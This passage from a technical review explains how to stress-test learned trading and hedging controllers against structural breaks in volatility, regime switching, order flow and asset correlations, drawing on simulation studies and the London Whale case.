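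The results form a set of curves, one for each old volatility, with the new volatility on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical. A robust controller has low, fairly flat curves that lie close together. The spread between the curves is the most direct evidence of how much the old volatility still affects the controller, because the hedge is equally difficult whatever volatility came before it. Flatness is harder to interpret, because hedging is more difficult at 40% volatility than at 10%, even for a controller that is given the volatility.

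The oracle benchmark accounts for that difficulty. It uses the true current volatility in the Black-Scholes formula, which gives the number of shares that offsets a small price move. The oracle's loss rises steadily with volatility, and the avoidable part of a controller's loss is roughly the amount by which it exceeds the oracle's at the same volatility.

The static-trained controller came close to the oracle only when the new volatility was near the old one. It did worst when high volatility followed a low-volatility warm-up. The refresh-trained controller's curves lay much closer together, and its loss after a jump from low to high volatility was much smaller. However, it performed somewhat worse than the static-trained controller on paths where volatility stayed low throughout.

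An ideal static estimate, which the network only approximates, shows how the error arises. Their training distribution for variance is an inverse gamma with shape 5.93 and scale 0.16. After 64 days at 10% volatility and k days at 30%, Bayes' rule in the static simulator gives an average variance estimate of about

(0.48 + 0.045k) / (36.93 + 0.5k).

The volatility estimate is 11% on the day of the break, 19% halfway through the hedge and still only 22% at expiry. An underestimate makes the hedger overreact to price moves. If the share is up 3% at the halfway point, the Black-Scholes hedge at 19% volatility is 0.36 shares per straddle, while the oracle holds 0.26. If the share then falls back, the larger holding loses more.

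Mueller and colleagues also use a plug-in benchmark, which enters the average training volatility (about 17.6%) into the Black-Scholes formula and does not adjust to observed data. They ran it in a separate test with no warm-up and no break. The benchmark slightly beat both learned controllers at volatilities between 12% and 17%, but did much worse than the oracle at high volatilities. The static-trained controller was generally a little better than the refresh-trained one in this test, and its weakness appeared only after a warm-up in a different market.

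The plug-in would be worth adding to the break test as well. Its loss can't depend on the old volatility, so a controller that does worse than the plug-in after a break would have done better if it had learned nothing from the warm-up. The oracle is a little unfair as a target because it is given the new volatility immediately. For a more attainable target, Mueller and colleagues also subtract the loss of the static-trained controller when it has had data from the new volatility all along.

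An average over simulated markets would have hidden most of these differences. The table gives losses on the risk measure that the controllers were trained to minimise, as a percentage of the starting share price:

| Test market | Static training | Refresh training |
|---|---|---|
| Static simulator | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Refresh simulator | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Volatility pair that most favours refresh training | 16.42 | 14.94 |
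| Volatility pair that most favours static training | 5.42 | 5.93 |

The gap between the controllers is 0.04 in the refresh simulator and 1.48, or 37 times as large, for the volatility pair that most favours refresh training. Many of the simulator's paths contain no redraw during the hedge, and many redraws land near the old value, so large breaks have little influence on the average.

Mueller and colleagues then varied the refresh probability and ran each controller through two tests, one with constant volatility and no warm-up and one with a break after a warm-up. With very rare refreshes, the controller did about as badly after a break as the static-trained one. With very frequent refreshes, it did relatively poorly in both tests, because the training paths no longer resembled a market with steady volatility. If volatility is redrawn every day, past prices carry no information about today's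 volatility. A wide range of probabilities in between, including 1%, nearly matched static training in the constant market and had a much lower loss after the break. The width of that range is reassuring, at least for this hedge, for a builder who can't estimate how often real breaks happen.

### The same comparison on real prices

Mueller and colleagues' backtest on S&P 100 stocks covered ten option payoffs, each hedged for 128 days after a 32-day warm-up. Over all periods, the learned controllers and two Black-Scholes hedges with rolling volatility estimates performed similarly on calls, puts, straddles and strangles, though the static-trained controller did slightly better. On the other six payoffs, including digital and barrier options, the refresh-trained controller had the lowest risk, often by a substantial margin.

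The clear advantage for a straddle in simulated breaks disappeared for straddles in the full backtest. This is roughly what one would expect from the simulated averages, since most real 128-day periods contain no large break.

To focus on changes in volatility, they calculated each stock's variance over rolling 21-day windows and divided the highest variance in each hedging period by the lowest. They kept the 10% of periods with the largest ratios. The refresh-trained controller again did best overall. On five of the ten payoffs, the static-trained controller now lost to the simpler of its rivals, a Black-Scholes hedge with an exponentially weighted volatility estimate.

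This fits the simulated result, but the selected periods can include some without a structural break. If a stock that normally moves about 1% a day falls 8% on one earnings announcement, its 21-day variance roughly quadruples, even though its ordinary behaviour hasn't changed. The selection also uses the whole hedging period, so it identifies turbulent periods after the fact. The backtest is better evidence that the refresh-trained controller copes with messy real prices than that it handles structural breaks.

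### What each score can reveal

The most useful single number is probably the excess loss over the oracle. For a break from old value a to new value b, it is

R(controller, a → b) − R(oracle, b),

where R is whatever measure of loss the tester has chosen. It reveals avoidable loss, and it lets the tester compare easy and difficult markets. It misses losses that the oracle shares. A controller can match the oracle almost perfectly in a market where both lose more than the firm can afford, so the report should include the raw loss as well.

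The oracle should have the same instruments, trading costs and limits as the controller, and it should receive the current parameters but not the date of a future break. The Black-Scholes hedge is a reasonable oracle if trading is free, but with costs it trades too often, and a good controller could beat it. One alternative is to train a second network that receives the true parameter as an input. Wang and Buet-Golfouse use a market small enough to solve exactly by dynamic programming, so their benchmark is the true optimum.

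Expected shortfall reveals rare, large losses that an average would hide. The share of worst outcomes being averaged has to be the same in every comparison. Mueller and colleagues use the worst 5%, while Zhao and Cai use the worst 10%, which gives a lower figure for the same controller. The tester should also calculate expected shortfall separately for each pair of old and new values. If all the runs are pooled, the worst 5% will come mostly from the high-volatility markets, and a bad reaction to a smaller break will not show up. Even within one pair, expected shortfall of the final loss does not show whether a controller nearly failed halfway through a run and then recovered.

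Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak within a run, detects that failure. It doesn't distinguish a controller that loses 20% in a week from one that loses 20% over a year. In hedging tests, the account includes an option whose daily value depends on a volatility estimate. If the tester keeps valuing the straddle above at 10% volatility after the break, the account won't show the 8% loss for a while, and the measured drawdown will be too small. Valuing the straddle at the simulator's true volatility avoids this.

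Time to recover can refer to the account or to the controller's behaviour. The account recovers when it regains its value from before the break, while the controller recovers when its risk or position returns to an acceptable distance from the oracle's and stays there. A sensible rule for the controller in the volatility-targeting example is that the book's volatility must fall to 12% or less. After the abrupt jump, the version with a 60-day half-life takes 93 days to meet this rule, and the one with an 11-day half-life takes 18 days.

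The time an account takes to recover its losses can be a misleading measure of how well the controller has adapted. A lucky rally may restore the money while the controller is still taking three times the intended risk, and a controller that adapted in a week may never make the money back if the new market offers fewer opportunities. Recovery time also doesn't measure how much the account lost along the way. Some runs will end before the account recovers, and leaving them out makes the worst controllers seem to recover quickly. A better measure is the share of runs that have recovered by fixed times, such as 20, 60 and 120 days after the break.

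A limit breach is any day on which the book exceeds a stated bound on position size, borrowing or risk. Counting breaches reveals dangerous behaviour that happened not to lose money. With a limit of 15% volatility, the slower book breaches on 41 days after the abrupt jump and the faster one on 8. The count doesn't measure how far the book exceeded the limit, and it misses losses that occur within the limits. It may also be zero because the system prevents breaches. Wang and Buet-Golfouse, for example, adjust every trade to the nearest permitted one, so no policy can exceed its limits. With a safeguard like that, the tester should record both the trade the controller requested and the trade that was executed.

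### Controllers that keep learning

The controllers in the straddle test adapt through their memory while their weights stay fixed. Other controllers also update their weights during trading. For these, the firm deploys the update rule too, so testing only the starting weights could make a controller look better or worse than it is. Updates may help a controller succeed where it would otherwise fail, but they may also fit noise or rely mostly on data from before the break.

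The controller's update rule should run during the test exactly as it would in live trading, with the same data window, schedule and delay. If retraining takes a night, the new weights can't be available the same afternoon. Every run must start from the original weights, because otherwise the controller carries what it learned from one simulated break into the next. Running a frozen copy of the controller on the same market shocks shows how much the updates contributed, and the control runs show how much they hurt performance when there is no break.

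Wang and Buet-Golfouse tested one such update after a change in a simulated carbon and credit market calibrated to European data. The controller starts with an analytic hedge that is exact only under simplified assumptions. After 25 weekly observations from the new market, it updates the hedge's parameters and adds a learned correction if the correction passes a gate. The gate compares the hedge with and without the correction on separate simulated runs, both in a reference market and in one with poor liquidity. It accepts the correction only if the upper confidence bound on the change in loss is zero or lower in both markets.

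They repeated this on 20 new seeds and kept the exact optimum hidden until all decisions were final. Regret in the table is the average excess loss over that optimum. Material harm means the final hedge's regret exceeded the analytic hedge's by more than 0.001.

| Change in market | Regret, analytic hedge | Regret, correction without gate | Regret, correction with gate | Corrections accepted | Runs with material harm, with gate |
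|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stable) | 0.0130 | 0.0054 | 0.0084 | 55% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.0310 | 0.0134 | 0.0172 | 70% | 0% |
| Severe | 0.0349 | 0.0136 | 0.0163 | 85% | 10% |

Under the severe change, the gated correction cut average regret by 53%, but it made 5 of the 20 runs worse, 2 of them materially. All 5 were among the 17 runs where the correction was accepted, since a rejected correction leaves the analytic hedge in place. Nearly a third of accepted corrections therefore made things worse, mostly by a small amount. With only 20 runs, the true rate of material harm could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

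This is probably because the gate relies on simulated markets. Twenty-five observations are few for learning how a severely changed market behaves, so the simulator can be wrong about the new market and make a harmful correction look safe. The gate also raised average regret in all three cases because it rejected some good corrections. To decide whether to keep the gate, a tester also needs the share of runs harmed without it and the size of the worst deteriorations, since average regret alone would favor removing it.

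The choice of update rule mattered more than the gate. Wang and Buet-Golfouse also tried pessimistic fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of each possible action from the data instead of correcting an existing hedge. With the same 25 observations, its average regret was 0.108 after the severe change, about three times that of the analytic hedge. In the stable market its average regret was 0.134, about ten times that of the analytic hedge. A firm that tested only a frozen controller would not learn that its update rule could do this much damage in an unchanged market.

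The controller in this experiment updated only once. A controller that updates weekly would update 26 times in half a year, and a bad update could affect the positions and data used for the next one. Later updates might repair the damage or add to it, so the test has to run long enough to include several updates.

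## Changing how often regimes switch and how long they last

A tester can create a regime-transition shift by editing a few numbers in the simulator's transition matrix, but most edits change several market properties at once, which can make a controller's losses hard to interpret.

### Editing a two-state matrix

Suppose the market moves from calm to stress with daily probability p, and from stress to calm with daily probability q. A stressed spell lasts 1/q days on average, and the chance that it lasts more than n days is (1 − q)^n. In the long run, the market is stressed on p/(p + q) of all days. One calm spell and one stressed spell together last 1/p + 1/q days on average.

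Suppose the training market had p = 0.01 and q = 0.10. The table compares it with three edited versions.

| Market | p | q | Average stressed spell | Days in stress | Stressed spells per 250 days | Spells over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 days | 9% | 2.3 | 0.2% |
| Longer spells, more stress | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 days | 33% | 1.7 | 30% |
| Longer spells, same stress | 0.002 | 0.02 | 50 days | 9% | 0.5 | 30% |
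| More frequent spells | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 days | 33% | 8.3 | 0.2% |

Cutting q to 0.02 lengthens stress spells but also raises the share of stressed days from 9% to 33%. If a controller then loses more money, it may have trouble with long spells or may simply be trading on more bad days. Cutting p to 0.002 as well brings the share back to 9% and isolates the effect of duration.

Lengthening the stressed spells changes either how often they occur or the share of days that are stressed. The number of stressed days is the number of spells multiplied by their average length, so if spells become five times as long and the share stays the same, they must become a fifth as frequent. The comparison therefore also includes a market with more frequent spells, which reaches 33% stress without making them longer.

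A short test can miss stressed spells when they are rare. In the market with longer spells and the same amount of stress, 61% of 250-day runs that begin in calm contain no stressed days, compared with 8% in the training market. An average over those runs would mostly reflect calm trading. The tester should also start some runs at the beginning of a stressed spell and compare losses by how long the spell has lasted.

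A controller trained on many stressed days can still perform poorly in a long stressed spell, because it also learned how soon stress usually ends. In the earlier example, the regimes have daily volatilities of 1% and 2%. Suppose an ideal statistical filter gives a 99% probability of stress, and three quiet days follow, each with a price move of 0.5%. That probability then falls to 40% with the training values of p and q, but only to 77% with q corrected to 0.02. A controller that learned the training values will therefore tend to rebuild its positions in the middle of a long spell.

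How well a controller handles shorter or longer regimes also depends on the length of its input history. On real data, Macrì and colleagues estimated a switching probability of 0.0002 per observation, which implies an average spell of 5,000 observations. Because these regimes were so persistent, they gave their controllers a longer history than in the simulated experiments. A controller tuned this way should also be tested on shorter spells, since much of its history might then come from a regime that has ended.

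The starting values of p and q depend on how the regimes are labelled. In *CTMSTOU driven markets*, Amrouni, Moulin and Balch (2022) fitted a simulator to bitcoin prices by matching the number of switches per day between rising and falling trends. They identified trends by comparing six-hour and twelve-hour moving averages, and ignored differences below a small threshold. A higher threshold would have found fewer switches. They applied the same rule to real and simulated prices, and a tester should do the same when comparing an edited matrix with history.

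### Other durations, orders and regimes

With a fixed transition matrix, stress has the same chance q of ending tomorrow however long it has already lasted, so its duration follows a geometric distribution. Real periods of stress may not follow this distribution. *A Regularized Vector Autoregressive Hidden Semi-Markov Model* (2018), a study of multivariate financial returns, credits Bulla and Bulla with proposing a more flexible alternative in 2006 because the standard model could not capture some of the dependence in returns over time.

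That alternative, the semi-Markov model, separates the length of a regime from the choice of the next one. When a regime ends, the simulator picks its successor from one table and draws a duration from whatever distribution the tester has specified. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives the link to an ordinary transition matrix. If regime k ends with daily probability q_k, and regime h follows it with probability r_kh, the daily matrix has

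p_kk = 1 − q_k and p_kh = q_k × r_kh.

A tester can use these formulas to take the training matrix apart and change only the durations or only the order.

Stressed spells can become more regular or more uneven in length while still lasting 50 days on average. Under the original geometric distribution, 30% of spells exceed 60 days and 2% exceed 200. If each spell lasts one day plus a Poisson-distributed number of days with a mean of 49, only about 7% exceed 60 days. If 80% of spells come from a geometric distribution with a mean of 20 days and 20% from one with a mean of 170, 18% exceed 60 days and 6% exceed 200. The long-run share of stress is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the average lengths of calm and stressed spells.

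The uneven version is probably the most useful test for a controller that trades as if stress will pass. In that version, a spell that has already lasted 60 days will last another 139 on average, compared with 50 under the geometric distribution.

Historical data are rarely enough to show which distribution is right. *Statistical identification with hidden Markov models of large order splitting strategies* (2010) notes that estimating durations without assuming the shape of their distribution takes many observations. Ten years of the training market above would contain only about 23 stressed spells, so it makes sense to try several shapes. If the break comes partway through a spell, the tester must also decide how long that spell has left. Unless durations are geometric, the remaining time depends on how long the spell has already lasted, so the simulator has to draw it conditional on that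 age.

Changing the order of regimes requires at least three, since two can only alternate. Suppose the training market always goes from calm to nervous to stressed and back to calm, with average spells of 100, 20 and 10 days. Reversing the cycle leaves the length, frequency and long-run share of every regime unchanged, but stress now follows calm directly. A controller that learned to cut positions during the nervous spell no longer gets that warning. A statistical filter with the old transition matrix would also be slow to detect stress, because that matrix rules out a direct move from calm to stress.

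Adding a new regime requires an extra row and column in the transition matrix. Starting from the training matrix, the tester could lower the daily chance of moving from stress to calm from 10% to 9% and use the remaining 1% for a move from stress to a crisis regime with a daily volatility of 4%. If the crisis regime has a 5% daily chance of returning to stress, crises last 20 days on average, occupy about 2% of days and begin about once every four years. Stressed spells still last 10 days on average.

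This break combines a new transition between regimes with market conditions the controller has never traded in. Also running the controller in a permanent crisis would show how much of the loss comes from the conditions alone.

### A market maker in one-sided order flow

A simulator can vary its conditions without testing a controller on changed dynamics. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, Zimmer and Costa (2025) trained a market maker in what they call a non-stationary order book, where the price trend and spread fluctuate around fixed averages. They tested the market maker with the same parameters. It earned more than a standard quoting formula, which is evidence that it can handle the kind of variation it was trained on.

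*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Moret and Lillo, 2026) changes the dynamics between training and testing. Its simulator is a limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell. Limit orders join the list, and market orders trade immediately against the best waiting offer. In each unit of simulated time, about 3 limit orders, 0.2 market orders and 2.8 cancellations of limit orders arrive at random. Every order is for one unit of the asset, and offers at the same price trade in order of arrival. The simulator tracks the market maker's place in each queue, which matters because an offer at the back may never trade.

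The controllers update their quotes about once per time unit. They can have one buy order and one sell order in the book and hold at most 8 units, long or short. Their reward is the gain on each trade relative to the mid-price (halfway between the best buying and selling prices), minus a penalty that grows with the square of inventory.

Controller A trained in balanced flow, where each market order was equally likely to be a buy or a sell. It observed the spread, the queues near the best prices and its inventory. Controller B trained in a market where the probability of a buy changed from regime to regime. The simulator drew each regime's probability uniformly between 20% and 80% and gave it a random duration that averaged about 60 market orders. B also received estimates of the current buying or selling pressure and the regime's age, and a measure of which of its quotes was more likely to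 trade.

Moret and Lillo ran each controller for 100 episodes of 100,000 order-book events. The table gives profit as a percentage of A's average in balanced flow.

| Controller and market | Average profit | Standard deviation across episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A in balanced flow | 100% | 10% |
| A in regime-switching flow | −39% | 34% |
| B in regime-switching flow | 37% | 11% |

Random variation in the simulated markets can't explain these differences, because the standard error of A's average loss over 100 episodes is only 3.4 percentage points. Each episode contains about 3,300 market orders across roughly 55 regimes, so A's losses did not depend on a single unlucky period.

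The reason B did better is less clear. B differed from A in its training market and its inputs, and Moret and Lillo evaluated these changes together. They also discounted future rewards by 3% per event for A and 0.1% for B, so the weight on a reward halves after 23 events for A and 693 for B. Only about one event in 30 is a market order, so losses that would take many market orders to develop carried little weight in A's training. Some of B's advantage may therefore come from its longer planning horizon. Training A with B's discount rate would test this.

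There is also no oracle benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the 63-point gap between B and A in balanced flow was avoidable.

### Inventory saturation

Controller A failed because it repeatedly hit its inventory limits, which Moret and Lillo call inventory saturation. Suppose 80% of market orders are buys. Buyers keep taking A's sell quote, so A becomes short. At 8 units short, the limit removes its sell quote, and A can trade only with the few sellers. It then holds the short position while the buying pressure raises the price.

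The losses can exceed what a market maker earns from the spread. Moret and Lillo estimate that a market with 80% buys rises by about 0.03 ticks per time unit, where a tick is the smallest possible price change. A controller that is short 8 units then loses 0.24 ticks per time unit. Even if it could fill every market order at half a tick from the mid-price, it would earn only 0.1 ticks per time unit. In a separate test with a fixed probability of a buy, A made money on average only when that probability was between about 40% and 60%, a third of the range used in the regime-switching market.

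Longer regimes make saturation more likely even though the range of buying and selling pressure stays the same. On average, buys and sells in this market differ by 30% of the number of orders, which is about 5 units over 15 market orders, 18 over 60 and 72 over 240. A market maker fills only some of these orders, and in short regimes the pressure often reverses before its inventory reaches a limit of 8.

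Moret and Lillo tested this by setting the average regime length to 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 market orders. The test isolates the effect of duration because the simulator draws the buying probability from the same range each time. A's average profit fell as regimes lengthened and eventually became a loss. Training A with five times the inventory penalty reduced this decline, so some of it was avoidable without giving the controller information about regimes. B remained profitable at every length, though it earned less in the longer regimes.

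Two further tests of B each ran for 50 episodes of 500,000 events. In the first, the simulator picked the average length of each regime at random from the same five values. B's average profit was 6.1% lower than in the market it had trained in. However, the random choice also raised the overall average length from 60 market orders to 93, and about half of all market orders came from regimes of the longest type. The 6.1% fall therefore combines the effects of longer and less predictable regimes.

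The other test kept the random lengths and changed the order of regimes. Each new regime had an 85% chance of keeping the previous one's direction, whether buying or selling pressure. B's average profit was 15.8% lower than in its training market. The range of buying probabilities was the same as in training, but pressure in one direction lasted about 620 market orders on average, compared with 120 in training. Moret and Lillo then fine-tuned B on difficult scenarios to produce a third controller, C, which earned more than B in both tests.

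B's estimate of order flow also depends on how long regimes last. Its filter assumes a fixed chance of a regime change after each market order, based on an average length of 60 orders, and ignores the possibility that a regime is more than 300 orders old. Fewer than 1% of regimes last that long in training, but 29% do when the average is 240. A tester should leave these settings at their training values, because a live controller wouldn't receive a corrected average when a break occurs.

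The simulator limits how far these results apply to real markets. Its other traders place orders at random and never respond to the market maker's strategy, whereas real traders might exploit a market maker stuck at its limit. All orders are the same size, regime lengths are exponentially distributed, and the imbalance never goes beyond 80% to 20%. Profit excludes fees, rebates and the cost of closing the final position. Inventory saturation seems likely in more realistic markets too, since any market maker facing persistent buying tends to end up short, but the size of the losses, and how much B's training would reduce them, could be quite different.

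### Lag when the regime changes

Long regimes are dangerous for a controller that accumulates a position, while frequent changes are worse for one that is slow to recognise or respond to them. A controller that acts on the true regime from three days earlier would have the wrong regime on 5% of days in the training market, where p = 0.01 and q = 0.10. This error rate falls to 1% when stressed spells become longer but fill the same share of days, and rises to 17% when they stay short but become more frequent.

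Some lag in detecting a regime switch is unavoidable. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (2026) explains that a moving average of m observations lags by (m − 1)/2 steps. A 21-day average lags by 10 days, which is as long as a typical stressed spell in the training market. The optimal statistical filter reacts faster, but it needs the transition matrix, which this kind of break changes. Trading adds another delay. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) assumes that a regime identified at the end of one day can affect the portfolio's returns only from the day after next.

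A faster filter produces more false alarms, as with the break detectors discussed earlier. Engelund (2026), in *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models*, also accounts for the harm done by identifying the wrong regime. Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, warn that a classifier that reacts too quickly can cause unnecessary switches between trading policies. Tests should therefore include trading costs, or the controller that switches most readily will look better than it is.

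*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) shows what lag at a transition can look like in a portfolio. The controller divides its money each day among ten funds that hold shares, bonds or commodities. An investment mandate sets different limits for three market regimes. Shares must make up 40% to 80% of the portfolio in Bull, 15% to 50% in Bear and at most 30% in Crisis. No portfolio satisfies both the Bull and Crisis rules, so a change between them forces the controller to trade.

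Yıldız and colleagues gave their controller a regime label from a statistical filter. Training rewarded returns and added a penalty based on the estimated probability that the chosen portfolio would break the mandate. They trained on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested from 2021 to May 2026, with no safeguard to correct the controller's choices. With the strongest penalty they tried, the controller broke the mandate on 4.8% of days, compared with at least 96% for controllers trained only on returns.

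Violations were more common just after a regime change. These rates come from controllers trained with a slightly weaker penalty:

| Regime | First three days after the change | Later days |
|---|---|---|
| Bull | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| Crisis | 25.6% | 12.4% |

The controller was slow to buy shares when Bull returned and slow to sell them when Crisis began. Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of the Crisis violations to lag in the regime filter. Roughly that share occurred in the first three days after a change, but some of those violations would have happened without the lag. If the violation rate in those early days had matched the later rate, total Crisis violations would have been only about a sixth lower. The sample is also small, with 97 Crisis days in the test period, about 18 of them just after a change.

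Another reason to doubt that the filter was responsible is that the test checks each portfolio against the filter's current label, which the controller has already received. If the filter labels a crisis a week late, the mandate's Crisis limits also start a week late, so the delay causes no violations. A simple rule that used the same filter and adjusted an equal-weight portfolio to fit the current label's limits had no violations on any test day.

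The lag is therefore more likely to be in the controller's response. The controller's input covers six days, so on the first day after a change, five of the six labels still show the old regime. A better filter would not fix that, but it would make the limits follow the market more closely, a benefit the violation rate doesn't measure.

In a simulator, a tester can separate these delays by recording when the true regime changes, when the label changes and when the portfolio first meets the new limits. The filter's lag is the time from the regime change to the label change, and the controller's lag is the time from the label change to the portfolio meeting the limits.

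These results come from ordinary historical transitions, but they suggest what deliberately changing the transition matrix would do. If the controller kept the violation rates in the table and every Bull spell lasted 50 days, it would break the mandate on 8.4% of Bull days. With 10-day spells, it would do so on 11.9%, because a larger share of days would come just after a regime change.

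## Changing how assets move together

A hedge can fail even though neither asset in it has become more volatile. Suppose a controller is long one share and short an equal amount of another, and each has a volatility of 20% a year. The volatility of the difference between them, the spread, is

√(20² + 20² − 2 × ρ × 20 × 20),

where ρ is the correlation between the two returns. At a correlation of 0.9 the spread's volatility is 8.9%. At 0.5 it is 20%, so the hedged book is as risky as holding one of the shares outright.

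A better hedge ratio removes little of this added risk. When two assets are equally volatile, the least risky hedge sells ρ units of the second for each unit of the first. A controller that still sells 0.9 units after the break has a portfolio volatility of 19.1%, and an oracle that switches to 0.5 units at once still has 17.3%. Cutting the risk further requires a smaller position. If the oracle in a test can change the hedge ratio but not the position size, almost all the added risk will therefore appear to come from the new market.

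Each share's returns have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that tracks the shares one at a time will not detect the break. For a monitor that tracks both shares together and is set to allow one false alarm in ten years, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about a week.

In the 2012 "London Whale" case, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. Its traders had built large offsetting positions in similar credit indices and relied on them to hedge each other. Packham and Woebbeking (2019), in *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing*, attribute part of the loss to these positions no longer moving together.

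A book with no short positions becomes riskier when correlations rise. Packham and Woebbeking consider 32 equally weighted assets with 25% volatility and an average correlation of 0.3. The book's one-day 99% value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days, is 2.09%. In their stress scenario it rises to 2.79%, which by their formula corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. A controller that can go long and short needs to be tested on both rising and falling correlations.

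### New levels and new dynamics

A break can move a correlation to a new level, or it can change how the correlation fluctuates around the old one. The dynamic conditional correlation (DCC) model, which the economist Robert Engle published in 2002, has separate parameters for the two. Each asset's return is its own volatility that day multiplied by a standardized shock, which has a variance of one. Write z_t for the list of all the assets' shocks on day t. The model then sets

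Q_t = (1 − a − b) S + a z_{t−1} z_{t−1}ᵀ + b Q_{t−1},

and the correlation between assets i and j on day t is

q_{ij,t} / √(q_{ii,t} × q_{jj,t}).

The matrix S holds the long-run correlations, and z_{t−1} z_{t−1}ᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of yesterday's shocks. The parameter a sets how strongly correlations respond to those shocks, and b sets how much of yesterday's matrix carries over. Their sum is the persistence, and 1 − a − b is the speed of adjustment, which is the share of any deviation from the long-run level that disappears each day on average.

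Suppose that a is 0.02, b is 0.96 and the correlation between two assets is 0.5, its long-run value. One day the first asset rises by two standard deviations and the second falls by two. The correlation falls to 0.39 the next day. If a were 0.04 and b were 0.94, it would fall to 0.29.

The table shows how to edit one property at a time. The typical deviation is the standard deviation of the correlation around its long-run level. For normally distributed shocks, it is roughly a(1 − ρ²) / √(1 − (a + b)²).

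| Market | Long-run correlation | a | b | Half-life of a deviation | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 34 days | 0.08 |
| New level | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 34 days | 0.10 |
| Stronger response to shocks | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 34 days | 0.15 |
| Longer deviations of the same size | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.985 | 138 days | 0.08 |

To strengthen the response alone, the tester raises a and lowers b by the same amount. Changing the persistence alone is harder, because raising b to 0.975 and leaving a at 0.02 would lengthen the half-life of deviations to 138 days but also roughly double their size. Halving a at the same time keeps the size about the same.

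Editing S alone produces a gradual break, because the correlation approaches its new level with the same 34-day half-life. For an abrupt break, the tester also sets Q equal to the new S on the break date. Neither edit affects the assets' volatilities.

A simple way to give two shocks a correlation of ρ is to draw independent random numbers u and e, then use u as the first shock and ρu + √(1 − ρ²)e as the second. If the break run and its control share random seeds and differ only in ρ, the first asset follows the same path in both runs, and only the second asset's path changes. If the controller treats the two assets differently, it makes sense to repeat the runs with the order of the assets reversed.

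### Why the entries cannot change freely

With three or more assets, a tester cannot choose each correlation separately. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must move together to some extent. In general the third correlation has to lie within

ρ_AB × ρ_AC ± √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_AC²)),

which here gives a range from 0.62 to 1.

Suppose the tester sets the correlation between B and C to 0.2 anyway, and each asset has a variance of 1. A portfolio that holds one unit each of B and C and is short 1.8 units of A would then have a variance of −0.84, which is impossible. A valid correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal and gives every portfolio a variance of zero or more. The second property, positive semidefiniteness, means that none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative.

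The limits on correlation tighten as assets are added. Two assets can have a correlation of −1, but the average correlation among ten assets cannot be below about −0.11.

If correlations change every day, the correlation matrix must be valid every day. The DCC model guarantees this when S is valid, a and b are not negative, and their sum is below one. *Semi-Static Variance-Optimal Hedging of Covariance Risk in Multi-Asset Derivatives* (Chatziandreou and Karbach, 2026) describes several alternatives. In one, a matrix X_t moves without restriction and the simulator uses X_t X_tᵀ as the covariance matrix, which cannot give any portfolio a negative variance. DCC is more convenient for testing correlation alone, because most edits to X_t change both volatilities and correlations.

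### Repairing or completing a matrix

The most general repair is to find the nearest valid matrix, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the entries. For the invalid request above (0.9, 0.9 and 0.2), the nearest valid correlations are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.27. The repair changes all three correlations, including the one the tester wanted to set, which ends up at 0.27 instead of 0.2. If the tester keeps the 0.2 and lowers the other two equally, they must be 0.77 or less.

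The repaired matrix also has an eigenvalue of zero, so some portfolio of the three assets has no risk. A controller that keeps learning during the test might find that portfolio and take a very large position in it, making a profit that exists only because of the repair. Requiring every eigenvalue to exceed a small positive number prevents this.

Factor-based scenarios avoid repairs by never producing an invalid matrix. Packham and Woebbeking give each asset a set of properties and write the correlation between assets i and j as

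exp(−(β₁ |x_i¹ − x_j¹| + β₂ |x_i² − x_j²| + …)).

Here x_i¹ is asset i's value for the first property, and each β controls how far a difference in that property lowers the correlation between two assets. Any non-negative values of β give a valid correlation matrix. The model of the London Whale portfolio used five properties: region, credit quality, maturity, index series, and whether the position was in a whole index or a slice of one. On March 23, 2012, the day the bank's management ordered trading to stop, β was 0.35 for region and 0.37 for credit quality. Two positions that differed only in region therefore had a modeled correlation of 0.70, and two that differed in both had 0.49. A tester can make investment-grade and high-yield debt less correlated by simply raising the credit-quality β.

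Packham and Woebbeking's risk calculation covers 93 positions with 4,278 pairwise correlations. The five numbers in β determine all of these correlations, which makes it practical to search for the worst scenario. Before any stress, the portfolio's one-day 99% value at risk was $339 million. Packham and Woebbeking looked for the worst values of β within a region that should contain 99% of outcomes, based on how β had varied over about a year. This raised value at risk by 12%, to $381 million. Without that restriction, it reached $621 million, 83% above the unstressed figure.

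The actual break was probably closer to the unrestricted case. After trading stopped and the bank began to sell, two neighboring series of the same index diverged. The β for index series had been only 0.05, so there was almost no sign in the historical data that this property mattered, but it was the main driver of the unrestricted worst case. Packham and Woebbeking cite earlier work that attributes the divergence to the bank's own sales. A controller that trades in large size could cause a similar break, which a simulator calibrated to historical data would not include.

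The formula also produces only positive correlations, so it can't simulate a pair of assets that switches from moving in opposite directions to moving together, a limitation that matters for many portfolios.

Chmielowski (2026), in *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests*, starts from the more common problem of an incomplete request. A risk manager may specify one or two correlations and have no view on the rest. Chmielowski fills in the missing entries so that the new covariance matrix is as close as possible to the old one, with distance d given by

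d² = ½ × the sum of (log λ_i)².

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the product of the new matrix and the inverse of the old one. They all equal 1 when nothing has changed. Chmielowski calls exp(−d) the plausibility of the scenario, which is 1 for no change and approaches 0 as the change becomes more extreme.

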